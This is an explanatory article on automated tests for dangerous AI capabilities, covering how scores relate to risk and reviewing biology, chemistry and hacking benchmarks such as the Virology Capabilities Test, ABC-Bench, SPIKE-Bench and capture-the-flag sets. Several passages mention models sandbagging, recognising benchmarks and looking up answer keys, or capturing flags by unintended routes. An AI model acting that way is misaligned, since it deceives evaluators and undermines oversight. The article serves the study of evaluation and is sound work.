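# Automated tests for dangerous AI capabilities: what they cover, what they miss and how far they can be trusted

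## What these tests measure and what a score can show

A dangerous-capability test is a structured check of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do things that could help someone cause severe harm. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. Evaluators mainly test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attack computer systems, or carry out AI research without supervision. These abilities emerge during training, and developers often learn what a new model can do only by testing it, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *Declare and Justify*, a paper on the assumptions behind such tests.

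A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could help cause severe harm, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno applies the term only to a skill that weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill does not automatically qualify.

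Developers test their own models, usually through a team separate from the one that builds them, and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Governments also test models. Britain does so through the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and America through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI's position is unsettled. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gave its name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and reported that its staff were answering informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) added that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Some nonprofits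 also build tests, including METR in Berkeley. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, its policy director, Chris Painter, described how tests are commonly used to set thresholds that trigger protective measures.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards or other action. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks that set such thresholds in advance, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on how its members test their models. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a weapon of mass destruction. If tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, the developer may have to add protections, restrict access, or hold back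 release or further training.

### Ability, willingness, safeguards and risk

People often confuse four properties that a test result might concern. Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up well. Willingness is whether the model does it when a user asks; developers train models to refuse many harmful requests. Safeguards are the technical barriers developers use to stop users from getting dangerous information or actions out of a model, including that refusal training and filters around the model. Risk is the likelihood and severity of actual harm, which depends on much besides the model.

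A model that refuses every question in a test scores zero, whatever it knows. Some developers therefore keep versions with weaker refusal training purely for testing, since a determined user might get past the refusals anyway. Similarly, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models before measuring how well they could attack a simulated company network, and warned that the results do not reflect performance in public use. Treating that score as a measure of what any subscriber can do would overstate the danger, but testing the public version with all its safeguards on could badly understate what the model knows.

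Risk also depends on who is using the model. Musheno describes a gate, the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible, and a ladder that an attacker climbs to reach it. A state weapons programme already has most of the rungs (staff, money, materials and laboratories), while a novice has almost none. A model adds the same few rungs for both, which may be enough for the state programme to reach the gate but leave the novice far below it.

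### The main kinds of test

In the simplest format, the question set, the model answers a fixed list of questions, often multiple-choice. In an agentic test, the model uses tools over many steps, such as typing commands into a computer, and its score depends on what it achieves. A trial with people compares a group that has the model's help with a group that has only ordinary resources such as the internet. The difference between the groups is called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task because of the model. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous material out of the model and judge what they get.

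Question sets and agentic tests are well suited to automation. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, counts an evaluation as automated if no human directly judges whether each answer is correct. An automated benchmark is therefore a fixed set of tasks that a program or another model scores. Once somebody has written the tasks and the scoring code, testing another model takes little more than computing time, and every model gets the same tasks and the same marking scheme. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a comparison based mostly on automated benchmarks takes days. It says realistic trials with people are extremely resource-intensive and may not be feasible for every model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from CAISI's parent agency,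 NIST, recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

Evaluators who need machine-readable answers tend to test what a machine can mark, so they may end up measuring a convenient proxy for the ability they care about. When a second model marks the answers, the Network wants evaluators to check a sample of its marks against human judgment. Benchmarks can also become saturated over time, meaning that leading models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

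Developers therefore tend to use the cheap formats as a filter. According to the Forum, a developer may first check whether a new model scores below an older one that the developer already considers safe. If it doesn't, evaluators test for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, meaning steps where would-be attackers usually get stuck. Only a model that gets past those bottlenecks clearly calls for a simulation of a large part of an attack, perhaps with human participants. In practice the stages overlap, but most models never reach the simulation, so much depends on what a benchmark score can show.

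### From a score to a harm

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis proposes asking two questions about any such result: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? She asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first task will manage the second. Both test knowledge of geography, but a multiple-choice score is direct evidence only of the ability to pick the right answer from a list.

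Her questions matter because the usual safety argument concludes much more than the tests measure. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the standard procedure in four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do them, and trigger some protective action if it succeeds. If it fails, people infer that the model is safe to release. To reach that conclusion, they have to infer ability from the score, real help for an attacker from ability, and expected harm from that help. Each inference needs a premise that the score itself cannot establish.

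A score shows a model's ability only if the test has construct validity, which means that it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, undermines validity and inflates scores by turning a test of reasoning into a test of memory. A model also undermines validity and inflates its score when it works out which benchmark it is facing and looks up the answer key, a case that *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses. Scores are too low when elicitation is weak, meaning that evaluators do too little to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. Barnett and Thiergart list adequate elicitation among the premises that any claim of safety needs. A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

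Whether a test result shows that a model could help an attacker depends on the task used in the test. Responsible evaluators won't ask a model to help build a working weapon, so they use a proxy, a safer task that resembles part of the job. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a low score is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. If an attacker can reach the same end by a route the evaluators didn't think of, a model can fail the proxy and still be useful to that attacker. Concluding from a high score that the model could help requires assuming that success at the proxy is close to sufficient, which is often harder to defend. For example, a model that spots errors planted in a written laboratory procedure, one of Batalis's cases, may or may not be able to help a person whose experiment has just gone wrong. Whether a test result holds outside the test's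 own conditions is called its external validity.

Researchers could in principle measure how good a proxy is. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest mapping tasks by their similarity and accepting a proxy only if results on it predict results on other, similar tasks. Their example threshold is an R² above 0.25 on fresh data, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance. This threshold is modest, but using it would improve on current practice, in which evaluators mostly rely on expert judgment. Researchers can run the check only on tasks that are safe enough to run, so they would still have to extrapolate to the dangerous one, and it may be impossible to remove that limitation.

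Even a perfect proxy would not show what an attacker could have done without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize red-teaming because it typically ends once harmful content appears, and reports rarely compare that content with what a motivated person could achieve using a search engine. They measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with the model by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with the model.

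Estimating harm from uplift requires numbers that no test of a model contains. The expected extra harm is roughly the number of people who will try, times the increase in their chance of success, times the damage each success would do. Expressing uplift as a ratio can mislead. Help that raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% and help that raises it from 10% to 50% both count as fivefold uplift, but over a hundred attempts the first adds 0.4 successes on average and the second adds 40. The Forum acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to turn test results into estimates of real-world risk.

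This last stage depends on the premise that evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, which Barnett and Thiergart call comprehensive threat modelling. They think evaluators with enough expert help might be able to justify this premise for misuse by people, though it would be difficult where the attacker is a well-funded state. They doubt that evaluators can justify it for AI systems acting on their own, because a system might find routes to harm that no human has noticed. Two other terms describe how close the field is to meeting such premises. Coverage is the share of relevant dangers, models and conditions for which a usable test exists and somebody runs it. Evaluation maturity is the extent to which the tests for a given danger are valid, repeatable, hard enough and run by independent evaluators.

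*The Evaluation Differential* observes that system cards report what the model did and a conclusion about safety, but rarely explain how the first supports the second.

### Why a fail can tell more than a pass

Passing one of these tests is the worrying result, because it means the model completed a task that looks dangerous. Rule-in evidence supports the claim that a model has a dangerous capability, and rule-out evidence supports the claim that it lacks one. The same test is seldom equally good at providing both. Luca Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) criticizes existing tests for this imbalance, because a model that fails them is probably safe, while a model that passes might or might not be dangerous. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through a weapons project, but a model that can answer them has met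 only the most basic requirement for doing so.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that, before any testing, the chance that a new model is dangerous is 20%. Suppose also that the test is fairly easy, so that a dangerous model passes it 95% of the time and a harmless one 50% of the time. Among 1,000 such models the results would look like this:

| Invented example | Pass | Fail | Total |
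|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless models | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| All models | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

Of the 590 models that pass, 190 are dangerous, or about 32%. A pass raises the estimate from 20% to 32%, which is unlikely to persuade a company to cancel a release. Of the 410 that fail, 10 are dangerous, or about 2%. A fail is far more informative because harmless models fail ten times as often as dangerous ones, while dangerous models pass nearly twice as often as harmless ones.

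A harder test reverses the pattern. If a dangerous model passes 60% of the time and a harmless one only 2%, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 88%, but a fail lowers it only to about 9%. Righetti worried that developers had plenty of easy tests but no hard ones, so once models passed them all, decision-makers would have no result strong enough to justify costly action.

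The failed test in the first example is reassuring only because of the 95% figure, which is an assumption about elicitation. If clumsy prompting means that a dangerous model passes the easy test only 60% of the time, and the figure for harmless models stays at 50%, a fail lowers the chance of danger from 20% to just 17%. This is the core of the objection to relying on failed tests that Barnett and Thiergart make in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't establish an upper limit, because better tools or further training might produce a success later. In one case they cite, a new set of supporting tools raised the same model's score on a hacking benchmark from 5% to 71%.

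Their position is compatible with Righetti's, though it sounds like the opposite. A model that passes a test can certainly do the task in it, but that may be weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Failing never proves that the model can't do the task, yet it can be strong evidence against danger if the evaluators tried hard enough to get a pass. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators have tried hard enough if they get more out of the model than any attacker would, even if they don't find its true limit. Evaluators could outdo amateurs if they have access to versions without safety training and are free to train them further. They lose most of this advantage if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because attackers can then retrain it too. Barnett and Thiergart did not think the evaluations of 2024 met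 their standard.

Many failed tests are also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model made too few attempts. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks an ability as a statistical hypothesis that its true success rate lies below some level that policymakers care about. At the usual 95% confidence, ten independent attempts without a success are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. To rule out a rate of 1%, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row. When they applied their methods to published results, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were based on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

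A fail also goes out of date, because users find better ways of prompting and equipping a model after its release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers leave a margin for such improvement or treat the result as valid for a limited period. Applying a result to the next model is riskier still. Developers who do so look for precursor capabilities, which are lesser skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they see them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the precursor comes first, and early enough for a scheduled test to catch it. If one underlying improvement produces both skills at once, the test for the precursor gives no warning.

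## Automated tests of biological and chemical ability

The first automated tests of biological ability used exam-style questions. Later tests pose practical laboratory problems, and the newest have a model carry out tasks itself with software tools. Leading models have reached or neared the top score on many of these tests. Chemistry has far fewer public tests, and the main one is still a set of exam questions.

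### Question sets on hazardous and general knowledge

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The public tests they found most often were the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

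WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was made to help researchers work on "unlearning", which means training a model to forget dangerous material. For that purpose, it's enough that a model gets the answers wrong once it has forgotten the material. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators have since widely adopted the biology questions as a stand-in for the ability to help with malicious use. That is a much bigger claim about what the questions measure, and they don't support it very well. Ho and Berg thought many of them resembled a science quiz more than laboratory work.

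The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to test whether AI systems could be useful assistants in biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover designing laboratory procedures, working with biological sequences, using research tools and reading figures. Developers usually report results for only some of its parts. In one of these, ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors that were added to published procedures. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble the ones people make. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure, which makes it hard to say what danger the test measures.

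In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice biology tests. By June 2025, they clearly outscored the experts and were close to perfect on most of these tests. Ho and Berg considered both WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated.

OpenAI still uses ProtocolQA, but in an open-ended version, which is among the tests for GPT-Rosalind-6 listed in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). This addresses Batalis's complaint that picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one, but not the doubt about planted errors. Tests of figure reading have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), which introduced a set of 100 routine tasks called BioBasicsBench, argued that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results, which include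 failed experiments and conflicting observations. A model could therefore do very well on published figures and still misread the raw data from an experiment.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built the VCT around troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Cai described the format in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on the group's work. The model gets a laboratory scenario with the information it needs and has to say which of several factors matter. Many questions include images. The questions often depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, and SecureBio intended their answers not to be available online.

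Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities, and SecureBio's current charts put the expert baseline at 21.6%. The baseline mainly shows how hard the questions are, even for specialists. It doesn't measure how often virologists solve problems at work, where they can ask a colleague or repeat the experiment, and a model with three times their score wouldn't necessarily be three times as useful in a laboratory.

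According to Cai, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, already matched the median expert on this test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In the latest result, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, three points above GPT-6 Astra and roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

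A model can sometimes score well on a test by exploiting patterns in the questions that have nothing to do with the subject. SecureBio has therefore made a second version, VCT-v2, more resistant to such shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that too. This makes it less likely that shortcuts explain the high score, though it doesn't rule out shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

The VCT was the only one of Epoch's three tests that wasn't saturated in June 2025. By the usual definition it still isn't, because the leading models score 61% and new releases were still gaining a few points at a time through 2026. But comparing models with human experts is no longer much use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any individual expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, and so did a model that SecureBio tested in April 2026. Once a model outscores every person who took the test, nobody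 can say what the difference between 54% and 61% would mean for someone working in a laboratory.

The scores also don't all move together. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on SecureBio's test of human pathogens and worse on its tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also read OpenAI's own results as mixed, with a slight decline on the tests for OpenAI's "High" biology threshold and a small net gain on those for "Critical", the level above. He worried that the model might recognise tests and deliberately underperform, but he said this was a general concern, not one based on anything particular in these scores. Ordinary differences between training runs could produce the same pattern.

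### Why Epoch trusted one test more than the others

Ho and Berg judged the VCT substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it is aimed at unpublished practical knowledge in virology, which someone who already has a textbook might still need. WMDP tests hazardous facts in the style of a textbook, and LAB-Bench draws on published information that applies to biology generally. The VCT's questions are also much harder.

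Like Righetti, Ho and Berg found low scores reassuring but still wouldn't treat a high score as proof of danger. A model with a high score might be able to guide an amateur, or it might be very good at self-contained questions but much worse at a long project in which the problem is unclear and the person describes it badly. Ho and Berg argued that benchmarks almost always leave out some real-world complexity, and noted that AI experts disagree substantially about how much this matters. They thought that models beating experts on the VCT lent special credibility to concerns about amateurs, but remained sceptical of inferring uplift from anything like a multiple-choice test.

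The VCT also consists of single questions with single answers, a limit that Cai acknowledged. In real use, a person can ask follow-up questions, which might help a model recover from a poor first answer but can also make an early mistake worse.

This asymmetry has already determined which protections a developer gave a model. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3, which it intends for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, but did not say that it had it. Ho and Berg thought that existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they largely agreed with the decision. These positions are consistent because, as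 scores rise, tests stop providing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability well before they provide strong evidence that it has one.

By mid-2026, precautions at this level had become common. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied equivalent protections to Claude Opus 4.8, and that OpenAI continued to rate GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but added precautionary measures. Another high score on a knowledge test changes very little for models like these. It remains unclear whether they could help experts or help someone develop a new kind of weapon, and questions with known answers are poorly suited to testing this.

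### Hands-on skill and access to laboratories

People who doubt that chatbots make biological weapons much more likely have a more basic objection, which applies to every written test. Some laboratory skills are physical, and people learn them by doing experiments and can't get them from text. Researchers call this somatic tacit knowledge. A model might answer every troubleshooting question correctly while its user still lacks the physical skill to carry out the advice.

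Ho and Berg accept that written tests generally miss this kind of skill, but they think sceptics may overstate its importance. When expert virologists discuss the risks from synthetic viruses, they treat it as one obstacle among several rather than the main one. Some tacit knowledge is also a matter of judgment rather than manual skill. For example, knowing which of five possible causes probably made an experiment fail is hard to write down and usually learned through experience, but a model can put that judgment into words. The VCT tests a good deal of this kind of judgment. A sceptic who believes tacit knowledge is the main barrier should therefore become somewhat more worried when models do well on the test, even if the manual part remains untested.

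I find this reply convincing only up to a point.

It counters the claim that written tests show nothing about the barrier. But an attacker with access to good judgment may still fail because of poor technique, and no written test can measure how often that would happen.

The second objection is that an attacker would need equipment that is hard to get. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that making synthetic viruses takes well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive to set up and run and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". Existing tests barely cover access to equipment. One reply to the objection is that quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories, legally or otherwise. Another is that an attacker might not need one.

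The first answer assumes a different attacker, someone who already works in a laboratory. That person probably has much of the manual skill and may mainly lack specialised knowledge, which is what the VCT measures. Written tests may therefore be a better guide to the danger from trained people than to the danger from complete beginners, although public debate usually concentrates on beginners. Determining the danger from beginners requires physical experiments, and the randomised trial that Marshall and colleagues describe found no statistically significant overall uplift for novices using models from mid-2025.

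### Tests in which the model does the work

The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) has models carry out practical tasks instead of answering questions. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), most of them at SecureBio, gave eight leading models a computer with programming and biology tools. The three tasks were to design DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence, write code for a laboratory robot that joins DNA, and get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. Every model attempted each task ten times, and a program checked each result against fixed criteria.

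For comparison, the team recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task, received $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. Together they spent 175 hours on the tasks.

| ABC-Bench task | Mean expert score | Number of experts | Leading models |
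|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 12 | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, but refused more than half its attempts |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% | 9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% |
| Evading DNA screening | 22% | 13 | Weakest results of the three; Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt |

Liu and colleagues report that all tested models beat the median expert on all three tasks, although three of the newest models produced no score on the screening task. The human baseline is also lower than the word "expert" suggests. The groups were small, and some of the biologists' mistakes were in programming rather than biology, even after the team corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation. Part of the models' lead may therefore reflect how well they write code. Coding skill isn't the same as superior biological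 judgment, though an attacker could use help with either.

Models had already scored 100% on two of the three tasks when the paper came out in June 2026, so those tasks could do little to distinguish future models. Models did worst on the third task, evading screening, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a published procedure. The other two tasks rest on well-documented methods. SecureBio has since run a more advanced version of the screening task on models without safeguards or trained refusals, a condition it calls "railfree", and reports scores of 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These scores do not necessarily show inventiveness. When GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on the screening task in July, SecureBio said the model had found a known method that would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice.

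Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, which is unusual for an automated benchmark. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model. A human assistant gave the model instructions and photographs of the equipment, loaded its code onto the robot and passed back any error messages. The team confirmed by sequencing that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

The model did better in the laboratory than it had in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that it had not always checked its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a human assistant kept returning errors until the code ran. The benchmark had therefore understated what the model could do with a little human help. The result slightly weakens the objection about manual skill, because a robot did the fine handling, but strengthens the objection about equipment, because the work required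 a robot. Three successes with a standard commercial kit are also weak evidence about harder work.

### The exploratory tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's newest tests rely less on known answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that Turner had not seen before. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, all from 2025 or 2026, so the answers are very unlikely to be in the training data. But relying on unpublished results keeps the sample small. If each result were a single yes-or-no prediction and a model got 15 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 86%.

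EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. It measures each method's accuracy on results the model hasn't seen and grades its novelty separately. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up dangerous directions that are hard to anticipate. This may well be true, but finding a new way to predict a protein's stability is very different from making a weapon, and the score doesn't measure how much of the ability would carry over to weapons work.

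The company Sequitur Research ran a third exploratory test, which simulates several weeks of laboratory work. The model had to design experiments on harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance once the run had started. This is closer to a whole project than any set of questions. But the test assumes a well-resourced, advanced facility, so it leaves out the difficulty of getting access to one. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for what result would be concerning, so no score on this test could currently trigger extra safeguards by itself.

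OpenAI also had two experts in pandemic science try to get ideas for new biological threats from a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios, which agrees with the weaker ABC-Bench results on unfamiliar problems. But this is the judgment of two people who deliberately used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge, so it is weaker evidence of what a skilled user could get. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI nevertheless rated the model High for biological and chemical capability. He doubted that it deserved the Critical rating but wasn't confident that it didn't.

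### Why refusal is a different measurement

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed unusually directly that a model's refusal rate does not measure its ability. SecureBio tested several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. With the external biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests on the advanced screening task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them, within a few weeks of the first, although the underlying model was still highly capable.

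Refusal benchmarks are useful, but Marshall and colleagues note that they measure whether a model responds to a request, not what it knows or can produce. Their BioTIER benchmark contains 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

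Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, looked at what models produce when they do comply. Their benchmark, SPIKE-Bench, has 631 prompts that request toxin-like proteins, based on entries in a public protein database. They gave each prompt once to 32 models and put the responses through three filters:

- Did the model comply? Another model judges this.
- Is the output a plausible protein? Software estimates how closely it resembles known proteins and how confidently it would fold. The team set each cut-off so that about 90% of the natural toxins in its dataset would pass.
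- Is the protein likely to be toxic? A classifier predicts this from its composition.

An output scores 1 if it passes every filter and 0 otherwise. The Functional Harmfulness Rate is the average score over all 631 prompts. It ranged from 0% to 50.7% across the models, with a median of 11.4%. There is no human baseline, so the rate can be used to compare models with one another but not with a trained biologist.

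A model's refusal rate had almost no correlation with this computed risk (ρ = −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1). GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the prompts and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet their computed risks were 24.1% and 24.4%. Among the ten models that refused nothing, the computed risk ranged from 0% to 24.4%. Some of those models couldn't write a plausible protein.

The overall correlation combines two different patterns, though. All five models that refused more than 90% of prompts had rates of 1.1% or less, so near-total refusal did limit risky output. Among the other 27, models that refused more tended to have higher computed risk (ρ = +0.47). Quan and colleagues attribute this to ability, since the models that refused some of the prompts were also better on average at producing valid sequences. Refusing a third of requests offers little protection if the answers to the rest are much better.

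Even this rate doesn't measure ability alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% because it refused everything, so its score doesn't measure how well it could design proteins. The toxicity filter also does little to separate models, since it typically flagged about 95% of the sequences it examined from models with a rate of at least 1%. Most of the difference between those models comes from whether they could write a plausible protein. Quan and colleagues describe the rate as a computational screening signal. They did not make the proteins, and passing the filters does not show that anyone could produce one, that it would be potent or that an attacker could deliver it.

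Refusals also complicate ordinary capability scores. SecureBio and ABC-Bench exclude refused attempts before calculating accuracy, so that refusals don't count as ignorance. But if a model refuses the most hazardous questions and answers the rest, the corrected score comes from an easier, or at least different, test. This is why Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score at designing DNA fragments is less certain than it looks, and why Liu and colleagues mark results with many refusals as low-confidence. Testing a version of the model without guardrails largely avoids the problem, but if the model is closed, normally only its developer and the evaluators the developer chooses can do that.

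### How far public tests cover chemistry

Developers often treat biological and chemical weapons as one category, but the tests they name in public are mostly about biology. In the "Biological and Chemical Capabilities" chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the headings for the High and Critical tests mention only biology. In the October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", all of them biology tests, and mentions medicinal chemistry only among the model's beneficial abilities. The equivalent list in OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 included virology troubleshooting, ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge.

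Developers may run chemical tests that they don't publish, and they can have good reasons to keep the details secret. But outsiders have little evidence for judging the chemical half of a combined rating. Biological and chemical weapons require different materials, equipment and expertise, so a high score in virology is at best indirect evidence about chemistry.

The main public alternative is WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. They have the same textbook style as the biology questions, and Ho and Berg already considered WMDP largely saturated in June 2025. Among the newer tests, SPIKE-Bench comes closest to covering chemistry, because toxins are poisons, but it measures protein design. None of the public tests described here covers chemistry the way the VCT covers virology, with hard practical problems and working specialists' scores for comparison.

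## Automated tests of hacking ability

Hacking is much easier to score automatically than biology, because evaluators can let the model carry out the attack. They can put a copy of real software on an isolated computer and have a program check whether the model broke in, whereas the SPIKE-Bench team could only predict whether a protein would be toxic. The usual proof is a flag, a secret piece of text that the model can read only after getting past whatever protects it.

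Success in such a test is also easier to interpret than a correct answer to a virology question, because a model has to exploit a flaw in the software to break into the copy but can answer the question without doing any virology.

Automatic checks can still mislead, usually because a model gets the flag in a way the evaluators didn't intend. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. On the ExploitGym benchmark, it captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the flaw it was supposed to use. The official score of 157 is the right number for comparing models on a defined task, but 226 is arguably a better guide to danger because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

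Sometimes the grading program is at fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes problems with SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in web browser components. Its public grader couldn't reliably identify which flaw had caused a crash, which limited how high scores could go. OpenAI now uses a second AI agent for that part of the grading.

### Staged security puzzles

The least realistic tests use capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that security specialists solve in competitions. The designers plant a weakness in each puzzle, so there is always something to find. Cybench, a public benchmark, has 40 of these puzzles from four professional competitions. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of them, and it solved them all, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card.

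Britain's AISI has its own set of 96 short tasks, which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would need, from some general technical background to more than ten years in security. No model could complete the hardest level before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

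AISI also converts these results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

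By then the tasks were almost too easy to measure the strongest models. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI can calculate a horizon for such models only because it limits how much computing they can use, which lowers their scores. It has also timed human experts on few of the longest tasks, so its estimates are least certain for the strongest models.

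### Known software flaws

The next group of tests uses real flaws in published software that its makers have since fixed. These tests can involve two skills, both of which an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw, and the other is exploiting it, which means using it to do something the software should forbid.

CVE-Bench contains 40 web applications with known flaws, and a model succeeds if it achieves any one of eight forbidden outcomes, such as reading private files. CyberGym contains 1,507 past flaws. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to crash the program in a way that doesn't also crash the repaired version. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a comparison of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI suspected that CyberGym was already saturated even though scores were below 100%. About 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify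 the flaw. The instructions also didn't make it very clear that only the described flaw would count, and leading models could crash more than 95% of the programs if any flaw was allowed.

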